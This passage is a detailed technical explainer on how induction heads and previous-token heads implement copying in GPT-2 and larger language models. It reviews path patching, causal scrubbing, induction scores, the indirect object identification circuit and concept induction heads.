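L4H11 doesn't find the previous token by matching its exact position embedding, for example by forming a query at position 56 that matches the embedding of position 55. When experimenters averaged GPT-2's position embeddings in groups of ten, so that positions 51 to 60 all had the same one, L4H11's attention pattern barely changed. GPT-2 could still repeat text correctly, and its performance only began to break down with groups of 50 to 100.

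The model also gets information about order because each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. Some heads in the first layers spread their attention roughly evenly over all of these positions. Each position's average covers one more token than the last, so the heads' output changes gradually along the text. This adds a second, more precise record of position to the residual stream.

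Early previous-token heads such as L2H2 and L3H3 use this record indirectly. Among nearby tokens, they give higher scores to later ones. Positions after the current token are masked, so the current token would normally score highest. But these heads also give a low score to any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself, which leaves the previous token with the highest score. This method is imprecise, and L3H3 gives the previous token only about twice as much attention as the token at its next most favoured distance.

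For L4H11, the ratio is about a hundred to one. L4H11 gives a high score specifically to the previous token, rather than favouring later tokens in general. It appears to combine the outputs of at least six earlier heads that each roughly identify that token. Blurring the second record of position just before layer 2 badly disrupted L2H2, but doing the same just before layer 4 hardly affected L4H11. Another experiment removed every fifth position's attention to the previous position in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's pattern even though the original position embeddings were intact.

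Wang's map fits this account. The heads in layers 1 and 2 read the position embeddings, while almost all the other heads, including those in layer 4, are coupled to these embeddings more weakly than would be expected by chance.

The method has a weakness when the same token appears twice in a row, as in "had had". At the second "had", the early heads give a low score to every matching token, including the previous one. L4H11 depends on their output, so it also has trouble finding the previous token. The problem is specific to immediate repetition. In a repeated passage, the two copies of "washing" are 65 positions apart, so a low score for the distant copy doesn't stop the heads from finding "job".

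### How much of an induction head's effect the circuit explains

*Understanding AI from the Inside* describes the two-head circuit as sufficient for induction in a small two-layer model. Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, measured how far this is true. Their model had two layers of eight heads, no MLPs and training on web text similar to GPT-2's. Its previous-token head was L0H0, and its induction heads were L1H5 and L1H6. (L1H5 has no connection with GPT-2's L5H1.)

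They extended path patching to cover any set of routes through a model. The experimenter lists the routes that a hypothesis treats as important. Those routes receive the real text, and the others receive a random text. If the hypothesis is right, the loss on each token should stay the same. The score compares the change in loss with the change that results when both induction heads receive the random text:

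proportion explained = 1 − (average change under the hypothesis) / (average change with both heads patched)

Patching both heads changed the loss by an average of 0.702 per token over the first 300 tokens of 100,000 ordinary web documents. This average uses the absolute value of each change, so decreases in loss on some tokens don't cancel out increases on others.

The minimal circuit is a hypothesis that the induction heads' queries depend only on the current token, their values only on the token to copy, and their keys only on the previous-token head. This hypothesis explained just 28.2% of the heads' effect. The researchers then added routes in three stages.

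| Hypothesis | Values | Queries | Keys | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimal circuit | 64.1% | 48.7% | 53.3% | 28.2% |
| Adding positional routes | 86.2% | 72.6% | 55.8% | 48.6% |
| Adding a three-token window | not changed | 59.5% with keys | 59.5% with queries | 55.2% |
| Adding parroting | not tested alone | not tested alone | not tested alone | 73.5% |

The positional routes made the biggest difference. Several first-layer heads attend partly to their own position, which adds a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream. The induction heads use this copy as well as the original. This adds a path through the model but doesn't change the basic mechanism, since the information still comes from the same tokens.

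L0H6 attends to several recent tokens, so the induction heads can match a longer run of text than a single token. In the running example, they could compare "cool job washing" at the second reading with the same words just before the first "dogs". A longer match would also help with ambiguous words such as "she". A window of three tokens was the shortest that worked well.

L1H5 also does parroting, which is a different behaviour from induction. It attends to earlier tokens that are generally likely to come up again, such as "Brazil", whatever the current token is, and raises their probability. In an article about the musician Jon Batiste, parts of his name and the word "Newport" became harder to predict when the researchers patched out everything except induction. Induction made one prediction worse in the same article, which mentions the Newport Folk Festival and then the Newport Jazz Festival.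 At the second "Newport", the original model predicted "Folk", so weakening induction improved its prediction of "Jazz".

The results for different kinds of token support this explanation. Before the researchers added parroting, their hypothesis explained about 76% of the effect on tokens where induction is useful, leaving an unexplained change of 0.219 compared with a baseline of 0.907. On uncommon tokens that had appeared earlier, whether or not induction could predict them, it explained about 46%, leaving 0.777 out of 1.444.

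The test covers everything the induction heads do on ordinary text, and much of that isn't copying a repeated sequence, so a low score doesn't mean that the circuit usually fails to copy. As Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues note, the test measures whether a set of routes is enough to reproduce the effect, so it can miss other routes that also produce it.

Causal scrubbing, a more general method that includes path patching as a special case, gave similar results in a model with the same design and the same three heads. The test covered only tokens after which induction tends to be useful. Patching the two induction heads raised the average loss on these tokens from 0.160 to 0.213. Each hypothesis's score was the share of this increase that it removed. The minimal circuit scored 35%. Adding the average effect of the first-layer heads' attention to the current and previous tokens raised the score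 to 62%, and using a three-token window raised it to 76%.

Most of the remaining gap came from irregular attention in the first layer. Three heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token, which has nearly the same effect as attending to the current token alone. Accounting for this raised the score to 86%. The previous-token head also does not attend only to the previous token. For example, it often skips "a" or "an" and attends to the word before it, and at a full stop it attends more than usual to the full stop itself. Adding a simple rule for such cases raised the score to 89%.

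These scores are higher than those from path patching partly because the tokens were chosen to suit induction. Causal scrubbing also compared average losses, so errors in opposite directions could cancel out. Both methods show that the minimal circuit explains only about a third of what these induction heads do.

### What carries over to GPT-2

The percentages apply only to the two-layer model, and nobody has published the same breakdown for GPT-2's induction heads. Wang and colleagues did find that the output of previous-token heads feeds into the keys of induction heads in GPT-2, as it does in the two-layer model. But GPT-2 uses several previous-token heads in layers 1 to 4 instead of a single one in the first layer.

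The two models also handle position differently. The small model uses position embeddings only to compute attention scores and never adds them to the residual stream. One head therefore can't pass an earlier token's position embedding to another, which rules out the simplest form of the Q-composition circuit. GPT-2 adds position embeddings to the residual stream, so a test on the small model can't show whether GPT-2 uses such a circuit.

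GPT-2's MLPs, which the small model lacks, seem to play a supporting role in induction. Wang ranked GPT-2's MLP neurons by their coupling with the five induction heads. The most strongly coupled neurons were concentrated in layer 4, the same layer as L4H11. Removing the top 100 reduced the induction gain by only 0.6%. Removing the top 1,000, or 2.7% of all neurons, reduced it by 19.5%, compared with 0.1% for random neurons.

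GPT-2's induction heads may also parrot on ordinary text, but parroting can't account for the model's near-perfect copying. In Wang's test, a block of 128 random tokens appears twice. A model that only parroted could favor the tokens that had appeared but couldn't identify which one came next. Spreading its probability evenly over 128 tokens would give it a loss of about 4.85 on the second copy, compared with GPT-2's 0.21.

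## Which heads and layers of GPT-2 show the copying pattern?

Five heads in the middle of GPT-2 small show the copying pattern most strongly: L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10. The pattern first becomes prominent in layer 5, one layer after the main previous-token head, and continues in weaker forms to the last layer. Published lists of induction heads differ, mainly because researchers chose the heads in different ways. A clear pattern doesn't prove that a head helps with copying.

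### A diagonal stripe

When a span of k tokens repeats without a break, the token to copy is always k − 1 positions back, or 64 in the dog-washing passage. So the position that an induction head attends to moves forward by one with each new token. In the table of attention weights, the large weight moves one column to the right with each row, forming a diagonal stripe.

The stripe starts at position 66, where the second occurrence of the text begins. A second stripe, 129 positions back, can start at position 131, where the third occurrence begins. In general, stripes can appear at distances of k − 1, 2k − 1, 3k − 1 and so on.

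Vaidya and colleagues found induction stripes in several heads across many layers of their whole-word GPT-2. They plotted four heads from layer 5 as examples. Two have both stripes, and the other two attend to recent words. They numbered the heads 1 to 4, apparently just as labels, so "head 1" is not necessarily L5H1. The plot shows the logarithm of each attention weight. On that scale, 0.01 is halfway between 0.0001 and 1, so a stripe can look clear even where the head puts little attention.

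Other kinds of head also produce stripes. A previous-token head produces one a single position back, and a duplicate-token head, which attends to earlier copies of the current token, produces one k positions back. In a plot of a long span, stripes 64 and 65 positions back look almost the same, but they can be distinguished with a numerical score. Wang and colleagues scored previous-token, duplicate-token and induction attention in GPT-2 small on repeated random tokens. L4H11 and L2H2 had the highest previous-token scores, and L0H1 and L3H0 were among the top three for duplicate tokens.

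### The induction score

The induction score measures how strong the stripe is in a given head:

induction score = average of A(i, i − (k − 1)) over the positions i in the second copy

A(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. A head that always put all its attention on the right token would score 1. In the 2022 test by Wang and colleagues, where k is 100, a head that spread its attention evenly over all available positions would score about 0.007. In 2026, Wang calculated the score on the same kind of repeated 128-token blocks used to measure the induction gain, and averaged it over 32 inputs.

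Random tokens remove clues from grammar and topic, and they also make the matches unambiguous. In the dog-washing passage, "she" appears three times, so a head could correctly match one copy and still attend to the wrong word. Fewer than one in ten sequences of 100 random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary contain a repeated token, so nearly every token in the second copy has exactly one match in the first.

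A high score shows that a head can follow the induction rule when the text offers no other clues. Because random tokens are very different from GPT-2's training text, the score doesn't measure how often the head follows the rule in a story or a news article.

### A census of attention by layer

Vaidya and colleagues divided attention into six categories to avoid inspecting every head by eye. The table shows how the categories apply to the second "washing" in the dog-washing passage.

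| Category | Example at position 120 |
|---|---|
| First token of the input | "we", position 1 |
| Five most recent tokens | "has this really cool job", positions 115 to 119 |
| Current token | "washing", position 120 |
| Earlier copies of the current token | "washing", position 55 |
| Token after each earlier copy (induction) | "dogs", position 56 |
| All other tokens | the remaining positions |

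For each layer, they averaged the share of attention in each category over all 12 heads, all tokens and all five passages. The induction share rose sharply at layer 5 and persisted in every later layer up to the last, layer 11. (In their own numbering, these are layers 6 and 12.)

The location of the previous-token heads helps explain why the rise comes there. The most precise one, L4H11, is in layer 4. Less precise ones in layers 2 and 3 could in principle supply induction heads in layers 3 and 4, but the census found no similar rise in those layers.

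The census is broader than the induction score because it counts attention to the token after any earlier copy of the current token. At the first "she" of the second showing, attention to "has", "had" and "really" all counts as induction, although only "has" is the correct next token. The average also includes the first showing, where there is usually nothing to copy and which makes up half of all positions in the passage that appears only twice. The census is therefore better for comparing layers than for judging how strongly any layer copies.

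Vaidya and colleagues took the sharp rise as a sign that layer 5 helps cause copying, and they tested this by altering the layer's attention. The census averages over all 12 heads in each layer, so it doesn't show which heads are responsible.

### Lists of individual heads

Three studies list induction heads in GPT-2 small. Wang and colleagues published the earliest of the three lists in 2022. Wang (2026) ranked all 144 heads by induction score. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) compared each head's behaviour with its average behaviour on web text and also reported induction scores for 20 heads.

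| Study | How the researchers picked the heads | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Effect on sentences with a repeated name, confirmed on random tokens | L5H5, L6H9 |
| Wang and colleagues, 2022 | Effect on the same sentences, but with a less clear attention pattern | L5H8, L5H9 |
| Adler and colleagues, 2026 | Largest change in behaviour when web text starts to repeat | L5H1 |
| Adler and colleagues, 2026 | Unusual behaviour on web text and an induction score of at least 0.9 | L5H5, L6H9, L7H10 |
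| Wang, 2026 | Five highest induction scores | L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2, L7H10 |

The list of five is the best starting point because it comes from a ranking of every head. It includes every head in the table except L5H8 and L5H9. Its only layer-5 heads are L5H1 and L5H5, so they probably account for most of the rise at layer 5 in the census.

The 2022 list is shorter because Wang and colleagues were studying how GPT-2 predicts the final name in sentences like the one about John and Mary, not trying to find every induction head. They traced the heads that affected the choice of name, then used random tokens to check whether two of them were induction heads. Both had induction scores in the top five. A head with an equally clear stripe but little effect on these sentences would have been left out, which probably explains why L5H1, L7H2 and L7H10 are missing.

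Wang and colleagues call L5H8 and L5H9 fuzzy induction heads. When a name appears for the second time, L5H8 attends to the word after the name's first appearance more than to any other word except the start of the text, but with a weight below 0.1. L5H9 attends to the same word and also to words before the name. Both heads affect GPT-2's answers on these sentences, so a head can matter for a task without having a strong stripe.

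The number of induction heads also depends on the cut-off. Adler and colleagues reported scores of 0.93 for L5H5, 0.92 for L6H9 and 0.90 for L7H10. Some heads in later layers have intermediate scores: 0.45 for L9H9, 0.44 for L9H6, 0.35 for L10H0, 0.28 for L10H6 and 0.15 for L10H10. Wang and colleagues had identified these five as name movers, which copy names to the end of a sentence, or as their backups. A cut-off of 0.3, which *Copy-Paste Language Models* used for other models, would give GPT-2 small at least eight induction heads instead of five.

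These later heads also help explain why the induction share in the census continues past layer 7. They attend to the right token less consistently than the top five heads, but often enough to contribute to the averages for layers 9 and 10.

Ranking heads by their output would give a different list. In the copying test by Wang and colleagues, L5H5 and L6H9 ranked only in the top 20 for direct contribution to the right token's logit. Most of the name movers and their backups also contributed to the right answer, even though the text was random tokens with no names. An induction head in layer 5 can also affect the prediction by changing what later heads read, which a measure of direct contribution doesn't include.

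### The larger GPT-2 models

Wang applied the same scoring to GPT-2 medium and large. In the table, depth is the position of a head's layer, from 0% for the first layer to 100% for the last.

| Version | Total heads | Five highest induction scores | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 144 | L5H1, L5H5, L6H9, L7H2, L7H10 | 45–64% |
| Medium | 384 | L7H2, L9H9, L11H1, L12H1, L18H5 | 30–78% |
| Large | 720 | L16H0, L16H9, L17H4, L19H4, L22H17 | 46–63% |

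In all three models, the highest-scoring heads are mostly near the middle. Medium has the widest range because of L18H5, which is six layers above the next head on its list. A head's name identifies it only within its own model. Small and medium both have an L7H2 on their lists, but these are different heads that happen to share coordinates. L9H9 is an induction head in medium and a name mover in small.

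Five heads are 3.5% of the heads in GPT-2 small but only 0.7% in large, so a fixed list of five probably misses more induction heads in the bigger models. This fits with Wang's finding that removing the top five affects copying much less in medium and large than in small.

### Tracing copying in GPT-2 XL without attention weights

Luick (2024), in *Universal Response and Emergence of Induction in LLMs*, found signs of copying in GPT-2 XL without using attention weights. Luick made a small change to one token and checked which other positions it affected. If GPT-2 copies "dogs" after the second "washing", a change to the first "dogs" should alter the residual stream at the second "washing", 64 positions later.

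Luick used blocks of 64 random tokens and showed each block twice, so the expected distance was 63. Luick shrank one token's vector by a few percent before the first layer, then ran the rest of the model as usual. After every attention step and every MLP, Luick measured the effect at each position as the length of the difference between the residual stream vectors of this run and an undisturbed one. Luick repeated this for each token and averaged the results over 32 sequences.

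Luick looked for the strongest effect at distances between 59 and 69 positions. In the early layers of GPT-2 XL, it was at a distance of 64, on the second copy of the changed token. In the middle layers, it moved to 63, the token just before that copy, which is where an induction head would attend to the changed token from. The shift happened gradually, roughly between layers 15 and 30 of the model's 48, or 31% to 63% of the way through. That is close to the depth of the top-scoring heads in GPT-2 small and GPT-2 large.

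The result held across a hundredfold range of disturbance sizes, with the effect roughly proportional to the disturbance at every distance. But the method can't identify individual heads, because it measures the combined effect of all heads and MLPs up to a given layer. Luick separated the contributions of attention and MLPs in Gemma-2-2B, a newer model from Google, and found them nearly equal. Luick didn't report this breakdown for GPT-2 XL, and tested all the models only on random tokens.

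### Comparing heads with their average behaviour

The method of Adler and colleagues does identify individual heads in GPT-2 small. They first measured how much attention one kind of token gives to another on average, across about 2 million tokens of web text. They also averaged the value vectors for each kind of token. From these two averages, they predicted what a head would write in a given text:

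deviation = 1 − cos(actual output, predicted output)

The deviation is 0 if the two vectors point in the same direction and 1 if they are at right angles. The prediction depends on which tokens are in the text but not on their order, so it can't reproduce induction, which depends on which token followed which. A head's deviation should therefore rise when it starts copying. The researchers could estimate the averages reliably only for common tokens, so they tracked the 1,000 most frequent ones.

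The researchers tested this on 500 passages of web text, each 128 tokens long and shown twice in a row. At the start of the second copy, the loss fell sharply and the average deviation across heads rose. L5H1 had the largest rise of all 144 heads. Tokens with a larger rise in deviation tended to have a larger fall in loss. This is useful evidence for L5H1 because the text was natural and they did not select the head by its stripe.

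Adler and colleagues also ranked the heads by their deviation on ordinary web text. L5H5 came 9th, L6H9 15th and L7H10 17th, but L5H1 and L7H2 were not in the top 20. The top three heads, L1H8, L1H2 and L1H3, carry information about position and have induction scores of zero. High deviation is therefore a sign that a head responds to context in some way, but the induction score is still needed to tell whether it copies.

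L5H1 could respond strongly to repetition and still rank low on ordinary text, where long repetitions are rare. The ranking also averages a head's output over many texts before comparing it with the prediction, so differences in different directions partly cancel out. Neither point explains why L5H5 ranks so much higher than L5H1.

The deviation and the induction score also agree in Pythia 160M, which has the same number of heads as GPT-2 small. Adler and colleagues measured both at 19 points in training. Before induction heads formed, the two measures' rankings of the heads were not significantly correlated. The correlation peaked at 0.71 as the induction heads formed, then declined somewhat as other heads began to respond to context.

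Wang's map provides a check that uses no text. A standard algorithm grouped GPT-2 small's heads by how strongly their weights are coupled, and it put all five induction heads in the same group in each of ten runs. In the run that Wang analysed, that group contained 30 of the 133 connected heads. If the algorithm had assigned heads at random to groups of these sizes, all five would have landed together only about 0.2% of the time. The five heads have similar connections, but the group also contains 25 other heads, so membership alone doesn't identify an induction head.

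### What attention patterns can't show

Attention to the first token can hide a head's preference among the other tokens. Suppose a head puts 0.80 of its attention on the first token, 0.15 on the correct token and 0.05 on everything else. Its induction score is only 0.15, although three-quarters of its remaining attention is on the correct token. If the first token's value vector is small, such a head could still help with copying despite its low score.

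A layer's average score can hide the difference between one near-perfect induction head and two much less consistent ones. On random tokens, L6H9 scores 0.92, which adds 0.077 to the average over layer 6's 12 heads. L9H9 and L9H6 score only 0.45 and 0.44, but together they add 0.074 to the average for layer 9.

Some heads in GPT-2 make the token they attend to less likely to be predicted. Wang and colleagues found two, L10H7 and L11H10, that do this to names. These heads also lowered the logit of the correct token on repeated random text.

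A head that attends to the right position may not be copying the token there. By the later layers, earlier heads and MLPs have added a lot of other information to the residual stream at "dogs", and a head that attends to this position can carry some of it along with the word. Adler and colleagues estimated how much of each head's deviation came from unusual attention and how much from unusual content at the positions it attended to. Attention accounted for about 60% in L5H5, L6H9 and L7H10, but only 32% to 46% in the name movers L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0. The induction pattern in the last few layers may therefore come partly from heads that carry information about the context, not only from heads that copy the next token.

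## Do GPT-2's induction heads all do the same job?

GPT-2's induction heads all attend to the token that followed an earlier match, but they differ in how long the match has to be. L5H1 copies mainly when at least two tokens in a row match, while L5H5 copies after a single matching token. In sentences with two names, the output of L5H5 and L6H9 also marks the name that has repeated, and later heads use this mark to choose the other name. Studies of larger models have found further differences between induction heads, but did not test GPT-2.

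### When one matching word is not enough

In the dog-washing passage, "both" appears three times, followed once by "from", once by "kind" and once by "went". On the second reading, a head that matches only the current token can't distinguish between the three. To copy the right word, a head must also compare some of the preceding tokens. The table shows the prefix length for each candidate in the first reading, which is the number of tokens in a row that match, counting back from "both".

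| Text just read | Prefix for "from" | Prefix for "kind" | Prefix for "went" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "lives we're both" | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| "north we're both" | 2 | 15 | 1 |
| "florida we both" | 1 | 1 | 27 |

The right word always has the longest matching prefix, but a head doesn't need to check all of it. Two tokens are enough to predict "went", because "we both" occurs only once in the passage. "We're both" comes before both "from" and "kind", so the head needs a third token, "lives" or "north", to tell them apart. These counts apply to the whole-word model that Vaidya and colleagues used. The public GPT-2 splits "we're" into two tokens, so a head there would need four tokens instead of three.

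The basic two-head circuit can't make these comparisons. A previous-token head leaves a record of "both" at "from", but no record of "we're", which is two places back. One solution is to have several earlier heads that each look a different distance back. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, constructed a two-layer transformer that works this way and found the attention patterns it predicts in small transformers trained on synthetic sequences. In the simplest version, the weight on each candidate depends on how many of the last few tokens match:

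weight ∝ exp(β × number of matching tokens)

Each extra match multiplies the weight by the same factor, e^β. Suppose a head compares three tokens after "lives we're both". "From" has three matches, "kind" two and "went" one. If β is 1 and we ignore all other positions, their shares of the attention are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If β is 3, "from" gets 0.95. A head can therefore favour longer matches while still giving some attention to shorter ones.

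### Long-prefix and short-prefix heads

GPT-2 small has two strong induction heads in layer 5, which look redundant on the standard test. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) found that the two heads respond to prefixes of different lengths.

The idea came from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's output as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a long list. Layer 5's 12 heads produce 64 numbers each, 768 in total, so every feature divides into 12 slices, one per head. The size of a head's slice relative to the total for all 12 roughly estimates how much that head contributes to the feature. The researchers noticed that several of the ten features most closely tied to L5H1 were active only when at least two tokens matched.

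They then tested the two heads without the autoencoder. On random tokens, L5H1's induction score was below 0.3 with a one-token prefix but over 0.7 with a prefix of two or more tokens. L5H5 already scored about 0.7 with a one-token prefix, and its score rose only modestly with longer prefixes.

The second test used real text similar to GPT-2's training data. The researchers found places where at least two tokens matched and replaced the token before the current one with a random token, so that only the current token still matched. In the running example, this would mean changing "job" in "job washing" but keeping "washing". L5H1's average score fell from 0.55 to 0.05, so it almost stopped attending to the token that induction would copy. L5H5 still scored 0.43.

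Kissane and colleagues also measured each head's direct contribution to the correct token's logit. L5H1's contribution rose sharply as the prefix lengthened, while L5H5's stayed roughly constant. They then examined cases in a random sample of ordinary text where either head put substantial attention on a token other than the first. L5H1 mostly attended to tokens with a long matching prefix, and L5H5 to tokens with a matching prefix of only one token. This check is useful because they did not select the examples by their prefixes.

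A long-prefix head can score almost as well as a short-prefix head on the standard induction test, because the test repeats a block of 100 random tokens and most tokens in the second copy have a long prefix. Only the first token of the second copy has a prefix of one token, and by the tenth the prefix is ten tokens long.

The difference also helps explain why Adler and colleagues found L5H1 the most responsive head when web text began to repeat, but ranked it well below L5H5 on ordinary text. Ordinary text contains many single-word matches, which activate L5H5 but not L5H1. When a whole passage repeats, nearly every position has a long matching prefix, which activates L5H1 too.

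Kissane and colleagues did not measure how L6H9, L7H2 and L7H10 respond to prefix length, so GPT-2 may have other long-prefix heads. They also did not work out how L5H1 detects the longer match. It could use earlier heads that attend two tokens back, or a previous-token head could pass on what an even earlier previous-token head wrote. Not every model divides the work this way. Kissane and colleagues point out that both induction heads in the two-layer model that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues studied responded to long prefixes. L5H1 and L5H5 attend to the same token on a long repeat, so they may still be able to replace each other there. Researchers can test this by removing several heads together.

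### Marking a repeated name

Kissane and colleagues estimated that about 90% of GPT-2's heads do at least two different things. They inspected the top ten features for each of the 144 heads and found only 14 heads whose features were all closely related.

The best-studied second job for GPT-2's induction heads is in sentences such as "Then, John and Mary went to the store. John gave a drink to". Wang and colleagues call this task indirect object identification, because the missing word is the person who receives the drink. GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of 100,000 examples. The researchers traced this ability to 26 heads, which work in three main steps:

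1. At the second "John", induction heads and duplicate-token heads add a signal that this name has appeared before.
2. At the final "to", four heads in layers 7 and 8 (L7H3, L7H9, L8H6 and L8H10) attend to the second "John" and carry the signal forward.
3. The signal changes the queries of the name movers, mainly L9H9, L9H6 and L10H0. They attend to "Mary" instead of "John" and copy the name.

At the second "John", ordinary copying by L5H5 and L6H9 would raise the logit of "and", which doesn't help GPT-2 predict a name four tokens later. The later heads instead use the induction heads' output as information about which name repeated. The fuzzy induction heads, L5H8 and L5H9, affect how strongly the heads in step 2 attend to that information.

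L5H1's preference for long prefixes probably explains why it plays no part in this circuit. In all 15 sentence templates, the repeated name follows a different word or punctuation mark each time it appears. Only the name matches, which is enough for L5H5 but not for L5H1.

To find out what the signal contains, Wang and colleagues replaced the output of the four heads in step 2 with their output from altered sentences. Some alterations changed the information about the name itself, and others swapped its position with the other name's. The table shows the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John", so a negative number means GPT-2 preferred the wrong name.

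| Information about the name | Correct position | Swapped position |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Swapped | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Position information affects GPT-2's choice of name more than information about the name itself. Swapping only the position information makes GPT-2 choose the wrong name, but it still favors the right name when only the name information is swapped.

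The induction and duplicate-token heads supply the position signal. Replacing their output with output from sentences where the position had changed lowered the logit difference by at least 88% as much as altering the later four heads did. Using sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. The experiment changed both groups of heads together, so it doesn't show how much of the signal comes from induction heads.

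### Before or after "and"

Wang and colleagues did not establish what kind of position the model used, but they suspected it was mostly the distance between the two mentions of the repeated name. It could not be the position counted from the start of the input, because adding text before the sentence barely changed the result, from 3.56 to 3.57.

Kissane and colleagues reached a different answer by removing layer 5's features one at a time at the second mention of the name. Hundreds of features were active there in at least one sentence, but only three reduced the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed. All three respond to a repeated token that earlier came just before or after "and". This suggested that the signal marks the repeated name as the first or second in a pair such as "John and Mary".

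The researchers tested this by replacing the attention output of layers 5 and 6 at the second mention with output from a sentence that had new names and extra text at the start and between the two mentions. The repeated name was still on the same side of "and". GPT-2 kept 93% of the logit difference, on a scale where setting these outputs to zero gives 0%. The extra text changed the distance between the mentions, so distance can't be the main signal.

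Changing only "and" to "alongside" did much more damage, leaving 43%. Five other substitutes left between 29% ("including") and 68% ("plus"). GPT-2 evidently relies heavily on "and", but other connecting words can partly replace it. Because the researchers replaced the output of all the heads in two layers, these percentages don't measure the contribution of L5H5 and L6H9 alone.

Ordinary induction could produce some of this signal. If the sentence starts with "John and Mary", an induction head at the second "John" attends to "and" and adds information about it to the residual stream. A later head could use this information to identify John as the first of the two names. If the sentence starts with "Mary and John went", the induction head attends to "went" instead, so any information about "and" must come from what earlier heads added at the position of "went".

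The later heads use the signal differently depending on whether the repeated name comes before or after "and". Kissane and colleagues followed the signal from layer 5 through L8H6 to the name mover L9H9. It lowered L9H9's attention to the name after "and" when that name was the repeated one, and therefore the wrong answer. If the repeated name came before "and", the signal instead raised L9H9's attention to the name after "and", which was then the right answer.

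### Choosing among several earlier copies in larger models

When the dog-washing passage appears for the third time, an induction head can attend to either earlier copy of "dogs" and the prediction will be the same. The choice matters when the earlier passages continue with different words, and the most detailed evidence about that choice comes from larger, newer models than GPT-2.

In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Alibaba's Qwen2.5-1.5B model a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* seven times in a row. Four induction heads in the same layer attended to the copies differently. One attended mostly to the latest copy, one to the first and one to all copies about equally. The fourth also spread its attention over all the copies, but included the words around the one to copy. When the researchers scrambled the words of the third copy, the last two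 heads almost stopped attending to it.

*A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (Saanum, Demircan and colleagues, 2025) tested more fully whether heads can use context to choose the right copy. The researchers arranged eight random tokens in four different orders, repeated each order eight times and shuffled the resulting blocks, so that what came after a token depended on the current block's order. In Qwen2.5, some induction heads in later layers learned over the course of the input to attend to tokens from matching blocks, while others in earlier layers did not. GPT-2's long- and short-prefix heads show a similar contrast, but both are in layer 5.

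Previous-token heads matter for this choice. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, removing the previous-token head L13H4 hardly affected how much L14H3 attended to tokens that had followed earlier occurrences of the current token, but L14H3 almost lost the ability to select the one from the right kind of block. The researchers suggest that chains of previous-token heads carry information about earlier tokens forward, one step at a time.

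Where a head attends sometimes depends on more than a matching prefix. In one prompt, the writer visits San Antonio, sees the Alamo, and then goes to San Francisco. The prompt ends with "After seeing the Alamo I realized how much I liked San". The word before this last "San" doesn't match the word before either earlier "San", but L19H3 in Qwen2.5-1.5B attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while L2H3 attended about equally to both. A set of 32 test prompts, made from 16 sentences with the examples in both orders, gave the same general result.

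Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, found both kinds of choice in Mistral-7B (about 7 billion parameters) as it read novels. Across all heads, a token with a prefix of one received 1.7 times the average attention for its distance, rising to 3.8 times for a prefix of two and 4.6 times for three or more. Sixteen heads that are especially useful for predicting words from earlier text chose the same earlier occurrence as a simple longest-prefix rule only about half the time.

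In about a tenth of the cases where these heads predicted a word, they were right and the longest-prefix rule was wrong. The earlier occurrence they attended to usually matched only the current word, not the word before it. For example, they completed "to pay the" with "coach" because of an earlier "to tell the coach" in the same scene. These cases are a biased sample, since the heads can only be right where the rule is wrong if they attend to an occurrence with a shorter match. Oskin did not remove any heads either, so the study shows where they attend and how well that predicts the next word, but not how much Mistral depends on them.

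### Copying tokens and copying meanings

An induction head that copies one token at a time would be poorly suited to translating a list of words, because the same word can have a different number of tokens in each language. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a second type of head that seems to copy whole words or their meanings. They tested four models with roughly 7 to 8 billion parameters: Llama-2-7B, Llama-3-8B, OLMo-2-7B and Pythia-6.9B.

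Researchers distinguish two types of induction heads, which they call token induction heads and concept induction heads. For example, one of the models they studied splits "waxwing" into "w", "ax" and "wing". Just before the word repeats, a token induction head attends to "w", while a concept induction head tends to attend to "wing", where the model has information about the whole word. To find concept heads, the researchers took each head's output from a text where the word was about to repeat and inserted it into a text where the word had not appeared. If this made "ax" more likely one step later, the head was probably carrying information about more than the next token.

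Feucht and colleagues then replaced the output of the top heads of each type with its average. In Llama-2-7B, doing this to concept heads made the model worse at translating and at giving synonyms and antonyms, but not at word-for-word copying. Doing it to token heads made the model worse at copying random tokens, but it could still translate. The model could still copy ordinary English words after either change, since either type of head could do this. The split was less clear in Pythia-6.9B, and some heads in Llama-2-7B attended both to the next token and to the end of the word.

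With 32 token heads disabled, Llama-2-7B began to paraphrase sentences it normally copies exactly. For example, it changed "in many cases have caught myself" to "I have caught myself many times". Llama-3-8B rewrote a short Python loop in a more compact form.

The usual tests on GPT-2 would probably miss a concept induction head. They use random tokens, which don't form meaningful words, so they tend to pick out heads that copy token by token. The whole-word GPT-2 doesn't help find one either, because each word is a single token and so starts and ends in the same place.

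## How much copying is lost when induction heads are removed?

Removing the five strongest induction heads from GPT-2 small eliminates about 61% of the benefit the model gets from repeated text. Removing a group of 30 heads that includes those five eliminates about 95%. In GPT-2 medium and large, the top five heads account for less than 5% of the benefit, probably because many other heads copy too. These figures depend on what the experimenter puts in place of a head's output. Some removals also damage the model in ways unrelated to copying.

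### Zero, mean and resample ablation

To ablate a head, an experimenter replaces its output and runs the rest of the model as usual. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros, mean ablation with the head's average output over a set of reference texts, and resample ablation with the head's output on a different text. All three remove the information the head carries about the current text, but each gives the later layers a different input.

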